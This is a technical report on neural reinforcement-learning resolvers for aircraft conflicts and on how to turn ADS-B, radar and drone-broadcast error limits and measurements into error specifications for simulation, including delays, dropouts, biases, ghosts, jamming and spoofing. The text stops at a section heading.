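# Noisy, delayed and missing surveillance data in neural aircraft conflict resolution

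## How a neural conflict resolver sees traffic

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. In en route airspace, where aircraft cruise between airports, trainee controllers in the United Kingdom learn to keep any two aircraft at least 5 nautical miles (NM) apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*). Two aircraft lose separation when they are inside both limits at once. A conflict is a prediction that two aircraft will lose separation if nobody acts. A conflict resolver is a system that chooses a change of speed, heading or altitude to remove the conflict. A geometric resolver uses a formula to turn positions and velocities into a manoeuvre. A neural (or learned) resolver instead uses an artificial neural network, a large adjustable function whose parameters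 a training program has tuned over thousands of simulated flights.

The usual way to predict a conflict is to find the closest point of approach (CPA), which is when two aircraft will be nearest on their current courses, and how far apart they will be. Subtracting one aircraft's position and velocity from the other's gives a relative position r and a relative velocity v. The closest approach then comes at time t = −(r · v)/|v|², at a distance of |r + vt|. For example, suppose two airliners at the same altitude are flying at 480 knots on tracks that cross at right angles, one 40 NM from the crossing and the other 44 NM. They are almost 60 NM apart now, but in five and a quarter minutes they will be 2.8 NM apart. Under a 5 NM separation minimum, they are in conflict but have not yet lost separation.

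A near mid-air collision (NMAC) is an approach closer than a set distance, which researchers choose to suit the aircraft. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2024) uses 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically for simulated air taxis. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 metres for package-delivery drones. One well-known study of airliners uses a 3 NM separation minimum, more than fifty times the drone figure. A position error as large as the drones' whole margin would barely matter to the airliners, so results for one kind of aircraft do not carry over to another.

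A resolver is also only one of several layers that keep aircraft apart. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes the layers that NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) envisage for drones. Planners first adjust departure times so that fewer conflicts arise. Tactical separation assurance, the resolver's job, begins about three minutes before a predicted NMAC. A detect-and-avoid function takes over at a minute or less, and an onboard collision avoidance system is the last resort.

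### From a report to a manoeuvre

Each decision the resolver makes starts with a measurement. An airliner's satellite navigation receiver works out the aircraft's position, and the aircraft broadcasts that position and its velocity to any receiver in range using automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B). A ground radar may separately detect the same aircraft. How these data reach the resolver depends on where the resolver runs.

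On the ground, a tracking filter combines successive radar detections and broadcasts into one track per aircraft, an estimate of where it is and how fast it is moving. The resolver takes these tracks as input. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes a centralised resolver of this kind, in which a single network receives the descriptions of all the aircraft as one list of numbers and issues instructions to all of them. The simulation advances in six-second steps because British radar pictures refresh at that interval.

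When the network runs on board, the aircraft may not share one picture of the traffic. Each aircraft treats itself as the "ownship" and the others as "intruders", receives the intruders' broadcasts directly, and runs its own copy of the network. Two aircraft in the same conflict can then have different data about it, for instance when only one receives the other's broadcast. Small drones share their positions through Remote ID, a broadcast identification system. Zongo and colleagues point out that every position in it comes from a GPS receiver, without the radar that verifies airliner positions. Bad satellite signals in one area can therefore corrupt a drone's own position and its neighbours' positions at the same time.

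From here, the two arrangements work the same way. Software arranges the traffic data into an observation vector, a list of numbers in a fixed order. The network turns the list into a probability for each available action, and the system selects an action. The command goes to a pilot or an autopilot, the aircraft responds, and the next round of reports gives the new traffic positions. This cycle repeats every 12 seconds in the airliner study below and every 4 seconds in the air-taxi study. An airliner at 480 knots covers 1.6 NM in 12 seconds, so even a perfect observation of its position is out of date by the next decision.

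### Learning to slow down, hold or speed up

Most neural resolvers are trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard formulation, the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The learner (the "agent") looks for a policy, a function from states to probabilities of actions, that maximizes the total discounted reward.

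In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) simulated Airbus A320s flying fixed routes that crossed one another. Each run had 30 aircraft with random entry times. The aircraft had to stay on their routes, and every 12 seconds each one could only slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

For the ownship, the observation contains the distance to the end of the route, the speed, the acceleration, a route number and the required separation. For each intruder, it contains the first four of these items, plus the distance between the two aircraft and the distance of each from the point where their routes cross. It omits coordinates and headings only because the routes are fixed, so the route number and the distance to the end of the route imply both. In the drone study by Zongo and colleagues, the observation explicitly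 includes horizontal position and heading, along with speed, distance to destination and previous action, for the ownship and up to five intruders.

The reward defines the policy's goal. An A320 scores −1 at any step where its nearest intruder is closer than 3 NM, which Brittain and colleagues call a "conflict" and this report calls a loss of separation. Between 3 and 10 NM, a graded penalty is meant to grow as the distance shrinks, and any change of speed carries a penalty of 0.001 to discourage needless changes. The graded term is −α + δd, where d is the distance in nautical miles. With the printed constants, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it is positive throughout this range, making it a bonus rather than the penalty described in the text. One of the constants is probably a misprint. The drone study uses the same form of reward with constants that fit the description, since the penalty shrinks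 to zero at exactly 500 metres, the range at which drones detect one another.

The agent receives a reward at each step, but a speed change made now may prevent a loss of separation ten minutes later. A value function accounts for this delay by estimating the total discounted reward still to come from a given state under the current policy. The A320 study uses a discount factor of 0.99, so a penalty fifty steps (ten minutes) ahead still counts for about 60 per cent of its full size. The value of a state therefore falls well before the aircraft get close.

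Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the training algorithm in the airliner and drone studies, uses both functions. The network has two outputs, an "actor" for the policy and a "critic" for the value. The program runs a batch of simulated traffic under the current policy and compares what followed each action with the critic's prediction. The difference is called the advantage. In its simplest, one-step form, it is r + γV(s′) − V(s), the reward received plus the discounted value of the new state, minus the value of the previous state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar states and those with a negative advantage less probable.

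PPO's particular contribution is to discourage large changes to the policy in a single update. If the policy gives "slow down" a probability of 0.30 in some situation and slowing down turns out well, the usual bound of 20 per cent means that the training objective improves as that probability rises to 0.36, but no further. The policy therefore changes in small steps, and one lucky batch of flights cannot overturn it.

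The number of intruders varies, but an ordinary network needs an input of fixed length. Earlier designs kept only the N closest intruders, or fed intruders one at a time, in order of distance, into a network with a running memory. Distance is a poor guide to importance, because a nearby aircraft that will clear the crossing well before the ownship arrives matters less than a distant one that will arrive at the same moment. Brittain and colleagues instead used attention. Their network scores each intruder by multiplying the ownship's processed state, a matrix of trained parameters and the intruder's processed state. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the intruders' states. This sum has the same length however many intruders there are, and training determines which intruders get high weights.

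The network computes the weights from the reported states, so a wrong report changes both how much an intruder counts and where it appears to be. If one of several intruders' reports never arrives, the sum has no term for that intruder, and the other weights are larger so that they still add up to one. The network then computes exactly what it would if that aircraft were not there.

With good data, the method performs very well in its own tests. Over 200 runs on each of three route layouts, an average of 29.99, 30 and 30 of the 30 aircraft crossed the sector without a loss of separation. Choosing actions at random got between 10 and 18 through. The same trained network maintained its success rate with 100 aircraft instead of 30.

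### Simulators, and how far the technology has come

Those A320s flew in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator from Delft University of Technology used in much of this research. Hoekstra and Ellerbroek (2016), in *BlueSky ATC Simulator Project*, wanted to make studies comparable. Each research group had been testing its own idea with its own tools and measures, and almost every idea looked beneficial. They therefore offered a free Python program that used plain-text traffic scenarios and required no licensed data. Hoekstra (2025) counted more than 100 citations of that paper and 236 "forks", or derived copies, of the code. BlueSky was not designed for reinforcement learning, so Brittain, Yang and Wei had to write an extension that runs 30 simulations in parallel. It cut training time from 5–8 days to 3–5 hours.

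In 2025 and 2026, research in the field is still largely done in simulation. Preliminary results for the 2025 NASA framework come from 150 encounters between pairs of drones. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) uses language models as the resolver and tests them on simulated drones in BlueSky. The models had high NMAC rates before fine-tuning, and training on decisions labelled by people lowered those rates. The ground-based agent of Carvell and colleagues handles avoidance between two simulated Boeing 757s at 30,000 feet. They note that most published set-ups are simple and that many leave out altitude changes, which controllers rely on constantly.

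In a January 2026 paper on human-in-the-loop testing, Carvell and colleagues wrote that no system in operation makes controllers' decisions for them. The closest candidate they named, a Eurocontrol prototype called ARGOS, uses hand-written heuristics and was not yet in service. With NATS, the main British air navigation provider, they tested two automated agents on exercises from its course for trainee controllers, and instructors marked the results. One agent follows rules, the other searches for optimal trajectories, and neither is neural. Both failed on safety in January 2025. In August 2025, the rule-based agent failed on safety again but passed everything else.

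One agent had no loss of separation in any exercise and still did not pass, because trainees must *ensure* separation. Their instructions must keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction follows, regardless of the wind or a slow pilot. The A320 policy's near-perfect count doesn't show whether it meets that standard, because the count doesn't measure how much would have had to go wrong before aircraft lost separation. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes the simulator used in these trials. Qualified controllers can watch an agent in it, intervene and replay what happened, so neural agents could be given the same examination.

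On 21 September 2026 the FAA launched an $875 million tool called SMART at three airports around Washington, as WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026) reported. SMART recommends changes to schedules and routes to relieve congestion. It is not a conflict resolver, though news reports can suggest otherwise. The head of the company that builds it told KUNR, in *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), that controllers would remain in charge of keeping aircraft separated. In the air-taxi study, Brittain and colleagues suggested using learned resolvers as advisers in the near term, with the algorithm recommending a manoeuvre to a human controller.

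### Exact states in training

A simulator has to store each aircraft's position to compute its movement. BlueSky's traffic module holds the state of all aircraft, and the easiest way to build an observation is to copy numbers out of it. NASA's framework similarly passes the states its simulator computes to the learning program through shared memory. The resulting policy is clean-trained, meaning that every observation in its training was exact and current.

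Brittain and colleagues explicitly assume that every agent knows where all the intruders are and how they are moving, and they name ADS-B as one possible source. But a broadcast of position and velocity does not include an intruder's acceleration, route or distance from a crossing, so a real system would have to estimate these from successive reports or get them from a flight plan. The agents in the air-taxi study need even more information, including each intruder's next five waypoints and last action.

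Papers in this field use "uncertainty" to mean different things. In the A320 study it mainly means random arrival times, which prevent the policy from memorising one traffic pattern, but the policy still observes each pattern without error. The air-taxi scenarios scatter aircraft by up to 100 feet around their assigned starting altitudes, which varies the true state but adds no error to the reports. That study also adds random position noise to imitate ADS-B, but the paper describes this noise as part of the evaluation after training and lists latency among the things the simulation still lacked. Zongo and colleagues reviewed earlier learned resolvers in 2026 and concluded that those resolvers assume perfect observation. Their own method allows for position errors but still assumes that every report arrives on time.

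Starting with exact states is sensible. If a policy cannot separate aircraft when it receives their exact positions, there is no point in adding noise, and failures are much easier to trace without noise. But a good score on exact states does not show that the policy will work with real surveillance data, where errors are ordinarily metres to tens of metres and can be far larger under interference.

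### What a single observation leaves open

In a Markov decision process, the present state and action must contain everything that helps to predict the next state, so that earlier history adds nothing. Exact positions, speeds and routes come close to meeting this Markov condition. If a simulated A320 is 12 NM from a crossing at a known speed, where it was a minute ago hardly matters.

Suppose the policy receives a report instead of the true state, and an intruder's last report is 15 seconds old and gives a speed of 480 knots. The aircraft has since flown 2 NM, perhaps straight ahead or into a turn. The same observation now fits several true situations, which may call for different actions, such as slowing down in one and holding speed in another. A network whose only input is the latest observation must give the same action probabilities in all of them. Training on that input can find the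 best compromise but cannot remove the ambiguity.

Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process. It keeps the states, actions and rewards and adds a probability distribution, O(observation | true state), which gives the probability of each observation for a given true state. The true state still evolves as before, and the reward still depends on it because collisions depend on the aircraft's actual positions. Zongo and colleagues use this separation in training. The policy acts on the corrupted observation, while the simulator computes the reward from the true positions.

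Under these conditions, past observations become useful again. If three earlier reports show an intruder beginning to turn, a further turn is more likely, and an aircraft that was present six seconds ago is probably still there even if its latest broadcast did not arrive. In principle, the best policy uses the whole record of observations and actions, or a summary called a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible true state. Designers of collision avoidance systems adopted this formulation some time ago. Yarramreddy and colleagues note that ACAS X, the successor to the collision avoidance system that airliners carry, is based on a partially observable model. The policies in the A320 and drone resolvers described above use only the current observation.

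Some partial observability exists even with flawless data. A drone in the study by Zongo and colleagues detects others only within 500 metres, and no aircraft can observe what its neighbours will do next. A policy trained on clean data adapts to these gaps during training, but that training includes no wrong positions, old reports, or aircraft that are present but missing from the traffic list.

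## Specifying the errors in ADS-B, radar and drone position reports

To train or test a resolver on these errors, an engineer must first describe them in numbers that a simulator can reproduce. A phrase like "30 metres of noise" leaves too much open. The position that a resolver holds for an aircraft at time t has roughly the form

z(t) = x(t − a) + b + n

where x is the aircraft's true position, a is the age of the report, b is an error that persists from one report to the next, and n is noise that changes with every report. An error specification gives a size or a probability distribution for a, b and n. It also gives the chance that no report arrives, the chance that z has nothing to do with x, and the extent to which neighbouring aircraft share an error.

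Aviation standards set limits on most of these quantities. The limits are a good starting point, but the specification also needs measurements, because working equipment usually performs better than its limit and faulty equipment can perform far worse.

### What ADS-B equipment must achieve

In the United States, *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, in the government's online eCFR, sets the limits for compulsory ADS-B equipment. As of July 2026, an aircraft must broadcast its position and velocity, along with several indicators of how good those data are. Its position error must be below 0.05 NM (93 metres) and its velocity error below 10 metres per second.

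Those two figures concern accuracy, the typical error of equipment that works as intended. Integrity concerns large errors that the equipment fails to detect. For these, the aircraft broadcasts a containment radius, which must be under 0.2 NM (370 metres). The chance that the true position lies outside that radius must be at most one in ten million, per flight hour or per sample. The chance that a malfunction causes the aircraft to transmit false or misleading information has a separate limit of one in 100,000 per flight hour, a hundred times higher than the hourly containment limit.

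An aircraft has 10 seconds to broadcast a change in most of its quality indicators and 12 seconds for a change in the containment radius. A resolver can therefore act on a position whose stated quality is out of date.

Also, no more than 2.0 seconds may pass between measuring a position and transmitting it. The aircraft must extrapolate the position to the time of transmission, leaving no more than 0.6 seconds of the delay uncorrected. At 480 knots, an aircraft travels 148 metres in 0.6 seconds, which is more than the accuracy allowance, and in steady flight this error always places the aircraft behind its true position. An airborne aircraft must transmit its position and velocity at least once a second.

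The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets a slightly tighter limit on delay. *CS ACNS.D.ADSB.110 Horizontal position and velocity data refresh rate* and the provisions that follow it require the aircraft to calculate its position at least once a second and allow the ADS-B system to add at most 1.5 seconds of total latency. EASA's guidance accepts intervals of 0.8 to 1.2 seconds from a source that nominally updates once a second.

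### From a 95 per cent radius to a standard deviation

An accuracy figure such as 0.05 NM is conventionally a 95 per cent radius, meaning that 95 of every 100 reported positions should fall within that distance of the truth. A simulator usually needs a standard deviation instead, applied separately to the east–west and north–south errors. If those two errors are independent and Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ, the probability that the total horizontal error is no more than r is

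P(error ≤ r) = 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²).

Setting this to 0.95 gives r = σ√(2 ln 20), or about 2.45σ. A 93-metre radius corresponds to a standard deviation of 38 metres on each axis, and a 30-metre radius to 12 metres. Entering 30 metres as the standard deviation gives the simulated aircraft a 95 per cent radius of 73 metres. Dividing the radius by 1.96, the familiar factor for errors along a single line, overstates the standard deviation by 25 per cent.

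Ground surveillance standards often use the root mean square (RMS) of the total horizontal error, which is √2σ under the same assumptions. An RMS of 500 metres means a standard deviation of 354 metres on each axis and a 95 per cent radius of 865 metres. All three figures describe the same error, so a specification has to state which measure it uses.

Gaussian noise also cannot represent an integrity limit. The US containment radius is four times the accuracy radius, and by the same formula a Gaussian error would exceed it with probability 0.05¹⁶, or about 1.5 × 10⁻²¹, while the rule allows 10⁻⁷. Almost all of that allowance is for faults, which a simulator will never produce if it draws every error from the accuracy distribution. The specification therefore needs a second, rare error component for faults, with its own size and duration.

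### Limits for radar and for the controller's display

A radar measures an aircraft's distance and direction. *Required Surveillance Performance for reduced minimal-pair arrival separations* (Groskreutz and Muñoz Dominguez, 2015) models a secondary radar, which interrogates the aircraft's transponder, with a range error of 0.03 NM RMS and a direction error of 0.14 degrees at two standard deviations. At 20 NM from the antenna, 0.14 degrees is 90 metres across the beam. At 150 NM it is 680 metres, while the range error is still 56 metres. Radar noise therefore forms an ellipse that widens with distance, which a circle of fixed size represents poorly. For primary radar, which detects reflections from the airframe, the paper uses larger errors of 0.2 NM and 0.3 degrees.

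*Surveillance Accuracy Requirements in Support of Separation Services* (Thompson and Flavin, 2006) explains that ADS-B accuracy depends on the aircraft's own avionics, not on the range or number of ground stations.

The error in measured separation also depends on whether the same sensor tracks both aircraft. Thompson (2006) assessed the FAA's sensors by how accurately they measure the separation between aircraft, which is what a controller needs. If one radar tracks two neighbouring aircraft and its direction reading is slightly off, both reported positions shift the same way and the measured separation hardly changes. If different radars track the two aircraft, their errors can add instead of cancelling.

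EUROCONTROL, Europe's intergovernmental air traffic management organisation, publishes a specification for the whole surveillance system, whether radar or ADS-B supplies the data. These are the main values from the 2012 edition, as Groskreutz and Muñoz Dominguez reproduce them, with recommended values in brackets.

| Quantity | For 5 NM separation | For 3 NM separation |
|---|---|---|
| Update interval | 8 s (6 s) | 5 s (4 s) |
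| Share of intervals with a position update, per flight | at least 97% | at least 97% |
| Horizontal position error, RMS per flight | 500 m (350 m) | 300 m (210 m) |
| Missed positions in long gaps | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |
| Speed error, RMS, straight flight / turn | (4 / 8 m/s) | (4 / 8 m/s) |
| Direction-of-travel error, RMS, straight flight / turn | (10° / 25°) | (10° / 25°) |

At eight-second update intervals, an aircraft that only just meets the 97 per cent requirement misses an update about every four and a half minutes. A long gap is one longer than three update intervals plus 10 per cent, or 26.4 seconds at the eight-second interval.

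EUROCONTROL has since revised the document. The 2023 edition kept the 8- and 6-second intervals for 5 NM separation, according to Alford's slides for Airways New Zealand, *EUROCONTROL Specification for ATM Surveillance System Performance*. A proposed edition 2.0 was open for comment until 26 August 2026, according to EUROCONTROL's *Consultation* page. Anyone writing a specification should check the other values against the edition in force.

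SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Technical Specifications for PJ.14-W2-84f TRL6 Surveillance Performance Monitoring* (2022) sets out how software that implements the 2021 edition measures compliance. The software compares the position on the controller's display with the aircraft's true or reconstructed position at the moment of display, so any delay counts as position error. At 480 knots, a two-second delay accounts for 494 metres, nearly all of the 500-metre allowance. A simulator that adds 500 metres of noise and then delays the reports by two seconds therefore counts the error from delay twice.

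The RMS figure also excludes false reports, which have separate limits. For 5 NM separation, the software classes a report as false if its position error exceeds 2,100 metres or its position data are more than 10 seconds old. For 3 NM, the thresholds are 1,690 metres and 7 seconds. A system can therefore meet the 500-metre limit and still occasionally show an aircraft several miles from its true position.

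The specification mostly excludes equipment faults. Alford explains that it assumes aircraft comply with the avionics rules, and that a local safety assessment must deal with transponder or GPS failures. An assessment with ordinary traffic needs at least 36,000 measurement intervals, or 80 flight hours at eight seconds each. A malfunction that occurs once in 100,000 flight hours is very unlikely to appear in such a sample. The UK CAA's *Surveillance data performance requirements* also leaves part of this work to service providers, who must define their own limits for accuracy, availability, integrity, continuity and timeliness, and verify that they meet them.

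### Drone broadcasts

Position error limits for airliners are too loose to be much use for drones. The US rule permits 93 metres of error, almost twice the 50-metre separation common in drone studies. Remote ID positions come only from GPS receivers, so the error specification for drones that use Remote ID starts with satellite navigation error.

ADS-L ("ADS-Light") is a European format that lets drones and light aircraft report to one another. In *Autonomous Separation in U-Space*, Rahman, Vlaskin and colleagues describe its horizontal accuracy classes, which run from under 3 metres, through 10 metres, 30 metres and 0.05 NM, to more than 0.5 NM. Each aircraft broadcasts a message once a second that includes its accuracy class. Rahman and colleagues chose the 30-metre class for their simulations because they considered anything looser too permissive for drones. An aircraft with a 0.5 NM error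 can still report in this format, but that does not make it safe to separate at 50 metres.

*Effect of CNS Systems Performance on Autonomous Separation in U-Space* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2024), a companion paper, treats the accuracy figure as a 95 per cent bound and adds a model of late reception. In this model, an aircraft receives 67.5 per cent of messages within 3 seconds and 97.5 per cent within 5 seconds. The pattern comes from earlier research on ADS-B, not from measurements of ADS-L.

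No fixed dropout probability reproduces those two percentages. If each one-second broadcast arrived independently with the same probability, and 67.5 per cent of waits ended within 3 seconds, only about 85 per cent would end within 5 seconds. A specification should therefore give the distribution of gaps between reports rather than a single dropout rate.

ADS-L can also travel over the mobile telephone network, where each aircraft sends its position to a service provider and receives the others' positions from it. An outage at the provider could make every aircraft lose the positions of all intruders at once, whereas an obstructed radio link affects only one pair because aircraft exchange positions directly by radio.

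### What one antenna in Delft received

Verbraak, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2017) made the most detailed check of ADS-B against these limits in *Large-Scale ADS-B Data and Signal Quality Analysis*. They recorded broadcasts with one antenna on a high-rise building in Delft, near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, and used air traffic control radar tracks as the reference. Their January 2016 recordings cover five days and 23,853 flights. Aircraft were still being fitted with ADS-B at the time, so equipment has probably improved since.

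Latency was short, with most delays around 0.2 to 0.3 seconds and a smaller cluster around 1.2 to 1.3 seconds, so a single average would be misleading. Verbraak and colleagues attributed the smaller cluster to avionics that extrapolate positions in one-second steps. The estimates come from the 5 per cent of aircraft whose broadcasts best matched the radar, and the researchers warn that they are too low because the radar data were also delayed. On one flight by a research aircraft, a comparison with the on-board GPS recording gave an average delay of 0.21 seconds, although the clocks recorded only whole seconds.

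ADS-B position errors varied widely between flights. For 95 per cent of flights, the RMS difference from the radar track was under 472 metres, while the difference perpendicular to the track was under 52 metres. Much of the difference is therefore along the direction of flight, where a one-second timing discrepancy at 480 knots looks like a 247-metre position error. Some of the timing discrepancy may come from the radar, so 472 metres is too pessimistic an estimate of ADS-B error alone.

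The figure describes how error sizes vary from flight to flight, rather than a 95 per cent radius, and most flights had much smaller errors. To reproduce this variation, a simulator should draw an error size for each flight, then use it to draw that flight's individual errors. Giving every aircraft the same average noise would remove the few aircraft with large errors, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

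Missing reports were a bigger problem than latency. Aircraft transmit their position about every half second, but the median interval between received reports was 1.5 seconds, and around 10 per cent of intervals were longer than 10 seconds. If each broadcast had the same independent chance of being received, a median of 1.5 seconds would imply that only about 1 per cent of intervals exceeded 10 seconds. The measured share is about ten times higher, so losses were clustered in time, some aircraft had persistently worse reception than others, or both.

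Counting intervals understates how often a resolver will receive old data, because long gaps take up more time than short ones. If nine intervals in ten averaged 2 seconds and the tenth lasted 15, the long gaps would take up 45 per cent of the time. A specification should therefore give the distribution of report age when the policy acts.

The average interval also rose with the number of aircraft in range. ADS-B shares its radio frequency with replies to radar, so more traffic means more messages interfering with one another. Verbraak and colleagues add that a turning aircraft may shield its own antenna. Both effects make dropouts more likely in busy airspace and during manoeuvres, where they do most harm, whereas a simulator that drops reports at random spreads them evenly. More antennas on the ground would improve reception there, but would not help an aircraft that receives broadcasts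 directly from its neighbours.

About 11.5 per cent of the messages carried the lowest integrity value, which gives no useful bound on position error. Nearly all of them came from 868 aircraft that never reported any other value. For en route surveillance, Verbraak and colleagues required a containment radius below 1 NM. Of all reports, 88.3 per cent met that limit, rising to 99.84 per cent after they removed the 868 aircraft. The higher figure estimates performance if all aircraft complied, so the lower one is more appropriate for a resolver that has to work with mixed equipment.

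### Errors that persist

Two simulated drones can both have a 95 per cent radius of 30 metres and present a resolver with quite different problems. If the error is new in every report, successive positions scatter around the truth and averaging them helps. If the error is constant, the reports agree with one another and are all wrong by the same amount. A common model covers both cases and everything between:

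b(k+1) = ρ b(k) + √(1 − ρ²) σ w(k)

Here b(k) is the error on one axis in report k, w(k) is a new random number with a standard deviation of 1, and ρ determines how much of the error carries over to the next report. The errors are independent when ρ = 0 and constant when ρ = 1. If errors fade over a time τ and reports arrive every Δt seconds, ρ = exp(−Δt/τ). For one-second reports and a one-minute fading time, ρ is 0.98. The spread is σ for any value of ρ, so the 95 per cent radius alone does not determine ρ.

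Verbraak and colleagues found constant biases in practice. On one January day, several individual flights to or from Schiphol were consistently offset in one direction. Averaged over all flights, the offset was 16 metres east and 14 metres south, or 21 metres in total. They could not identify its source and considered it insignificant compared with the separation between airliners. For drones kept 50 metres apart, the same offset would be about two-fifths of the minimum separation, though the measurements did not include drones.

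Their September 2015 recordings contain an example of slow drift. The receiving system's clock was not properly synchronised, and its offset from the reference grew by 0.4 seconds a day. For an aircraft at 480 knots, this added 99 metres of apparent position error each day. The same clock error affected every aircraft the antenna received. Because the fault was in the receiving system, the quality indicators in the aircraft's messages would not have revealed it.

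EUROCONTROL's specification limits persistent errors separately from the RMS error. It recommends that no more than 0.03 per cent of reports belong to a run of three or more correlated errors larger than 926 metres. A single bad report is easier to recognise, but successive errors in the same direction can invalidate a controller's prediction of where an aircraft is going, which is the reason Alford's slides give for the limit.

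The length of a gap in reports depends on its cause. EASA distinguishes an ADS-B device failure, in which the unit cannot transmit, from a function failure, in which it can transmit but receives no horizontal position from the navigation system. Either failure can last for the rest of a flight, whereas poor reception can end within seconds. A simulator can imitate these short gaps by switching each aircraft between good and bad reception states. If the probability of leaving the bad state is 0.2 at each one-second step, bad spells last five seconds on average.

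### False positions and aircraft that do not exist

A false position is an incorrect position reported for a real aircraft. In the Delft recordings, one aircraft made more than 20 flights while its broadcasts placed it on the prime meridian, along a physically impossible track. Radar showed its actual position. Verbraak and colleagues excluded this aircraft from their accuracy figures, which is reasonable when measuring typical performance, but those figures therefore do not show how often such errors occur or how large they are. The fault continued from flight to flight, so a simulator that replaces an aircraft's position for one step at a time does not reproduce it.

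A ghost is a report that matches no real aircraft. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's method counts ghosts as false reports, along with split reports, where the system shows one aircraft twice. It classes fewer than three consecutive false reports with correlated errors as spurious, and three or more as a false track. For 5 NM separation, the 2012 EUROCONTROL specification recommends a limit of 10 uncorrelated false reports in an area of 900 square nautical miles over 450 update intervals. With eight-second updates, that is 10 an hour in a square 30 NM on each side.

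False positions and ghosts give the resolver different tasks. A false position usually leaves the correct number of aircraft in the traffic list but puts one in the wrong place, so the list omits it from its true position, where it could cause a collision. A ghost adds an aircraft that does not exist, and the main danger is an unnecessary manoeuvre that brings the ownship closer to real traffic.

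### Jamming and spoofing

Deliberate interference with satellite navigation can cause most of these errors in many aircraft at once. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, and the aircraft may then broadcast a larger containment radius or stop broadcasting a position. The specification should therefore represent jamming as degraded quality followed by a long dropout. Every aircraft within range of the jammer, including the ownship, is liable to lose its position over the same period.

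Spoofed satellite signals give an aircraft a false position that its receiver accepts as genuine. The aircraft then reports that position, possibly with quality indicators that look normal. The error may jump at the start or grow gradually from zero. Spoofing may shift the reported positions of all aircraft in an area together, or only some of them if other receivers reject the false signals. A test should include both cases, because shifting two aircraft's positions together largely preserves the distance between them, while shifting only one does not.

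False surveillance messages do not affect an aircraft's own navigation, but they give receivers on the ground or in other aircraft a report of an aircraft that does not exist, or a second position for one that does. Radar can contradict such a report, but small drones that rely on broadcasts alone do not have this check.

MITRE, a US research organisation, examined how GPS faults on nearby aircraft would affect separation measurements, compared with radar. It concluded that a containment radius of 0.5 NM near airports and 1 NM en route seemed adequate even under the worst combinations of faults it considered reasonable. That analysis concerned faults, and an attacker could create combinations of errors outside that range.

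How often interference occurs depends heavily on place and time. An average over all flights worldwide would be too low near an active jammer and too high in most other airspace, so a specification should take its rate from incident reports for the area where the resolver will operate. The resolver's performance during interference should be tested separately. If interference affects one flight in a thousand, simulations that include it at that rate will contain very few affected encounters, and a policy that fails in all of them can still have an excellent average result.

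### A working specification

The table combines the limits and measurements above into inputs for a simulator. Each standard deviation applies to one horizontal axis and assumes a circular Gaussian error. Where no duration or correlation has been measured, the entry gives the case to simulate.

| Source | Error type | Size | Duration | Correlation between aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADS-B, US limit | Position noise | Under 93 m at 95%; σ = 38 m | Simulate both independent and persistent errors | Partly shared through satellite errors |
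| ADS-B, US limit | Velocity error | Under 10 m/s | Simulate both independent and persistent errors | Mostly separate |
| ADS-B, US limit | Transmission delay | Up to 2.0 s, of which 0.6 s uncorrected | Every report | Similar in aircraft with the same equipment |
| ADS-B, US limit | Undetected position error | Over 370 m, probability at most 10⁻⁷ per hour or sample | Until detected, plus up to 12 s to broadcast the change | Separate for avionics faults, shared for satellite faults |
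| ADS-B, Delft 2016 | Reception gap | Half of intervals up to 1.5 s; about 10% over 10 s | Seconds to tens of seconds | Shared, because gaps lengthen with traffic |
| ADS-B, Delft 2016 | Constant bias | 21 m average offset on one day | Whole flight | Part common to all flights, part individual |
| ADS-B, Delft 2015 | Receiver clock drift | 0.4 s more each day | Until someone corrects the clock | Shared by all aircraft the receiver hears |
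| ADS-B, Delft 2016 | False position from faulty avionics | No practical limit | More than 20 flights | One aircraft |
| Secondary radar | Direction noise | 0.14° at 2σ: 90 m at 20 NM, 680 m at 150 NM | New at each update | Noise separate; bias shared under the same radar |
| European display, 5 NM | Position error including delay | 500 m RMS; σ = 354 m | Simulate runs of three or more updates as well as single errors | Partly shared through sensors and processing |
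| European display, 5 NM | Long gap | More than 26.4 s | The gap itself | Shared if a sensor fails |
| European display, 5 NM | Ghost report | 10 per 900 square NM in 450 updates (recommended limit) | One or two updates; longer for a false track | No real aircraft involved |
| ADS-L drones, 30 m class | Position noise | 30 m at 95%; σ = 12 m | Simulate both independent and persistent errors | Partly shared through satellite errors |
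| ADS-L drones, assumed model | Late reception | 67.5% within 3 s; 97.5% within 5 s | Seconds | Separate by radio; shared in a network outage |
| Jamming | Degraded or missing position | No usable position in the worst case | As long as the aircraft is in range | Shared across the area, including the ownship |
| Satellite signal spoofing | False position, sudden or gradual | No practical limit | As long as the receiver accepts the signals | Simulate both a shared displacement and a single affected aircraft |
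| False surveillance messages | Non-existent aircraft or duplicate position | Any position | As long as the messages continue | Shared by all receivers in range |

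## What a position or timing error does to a conflict calculation

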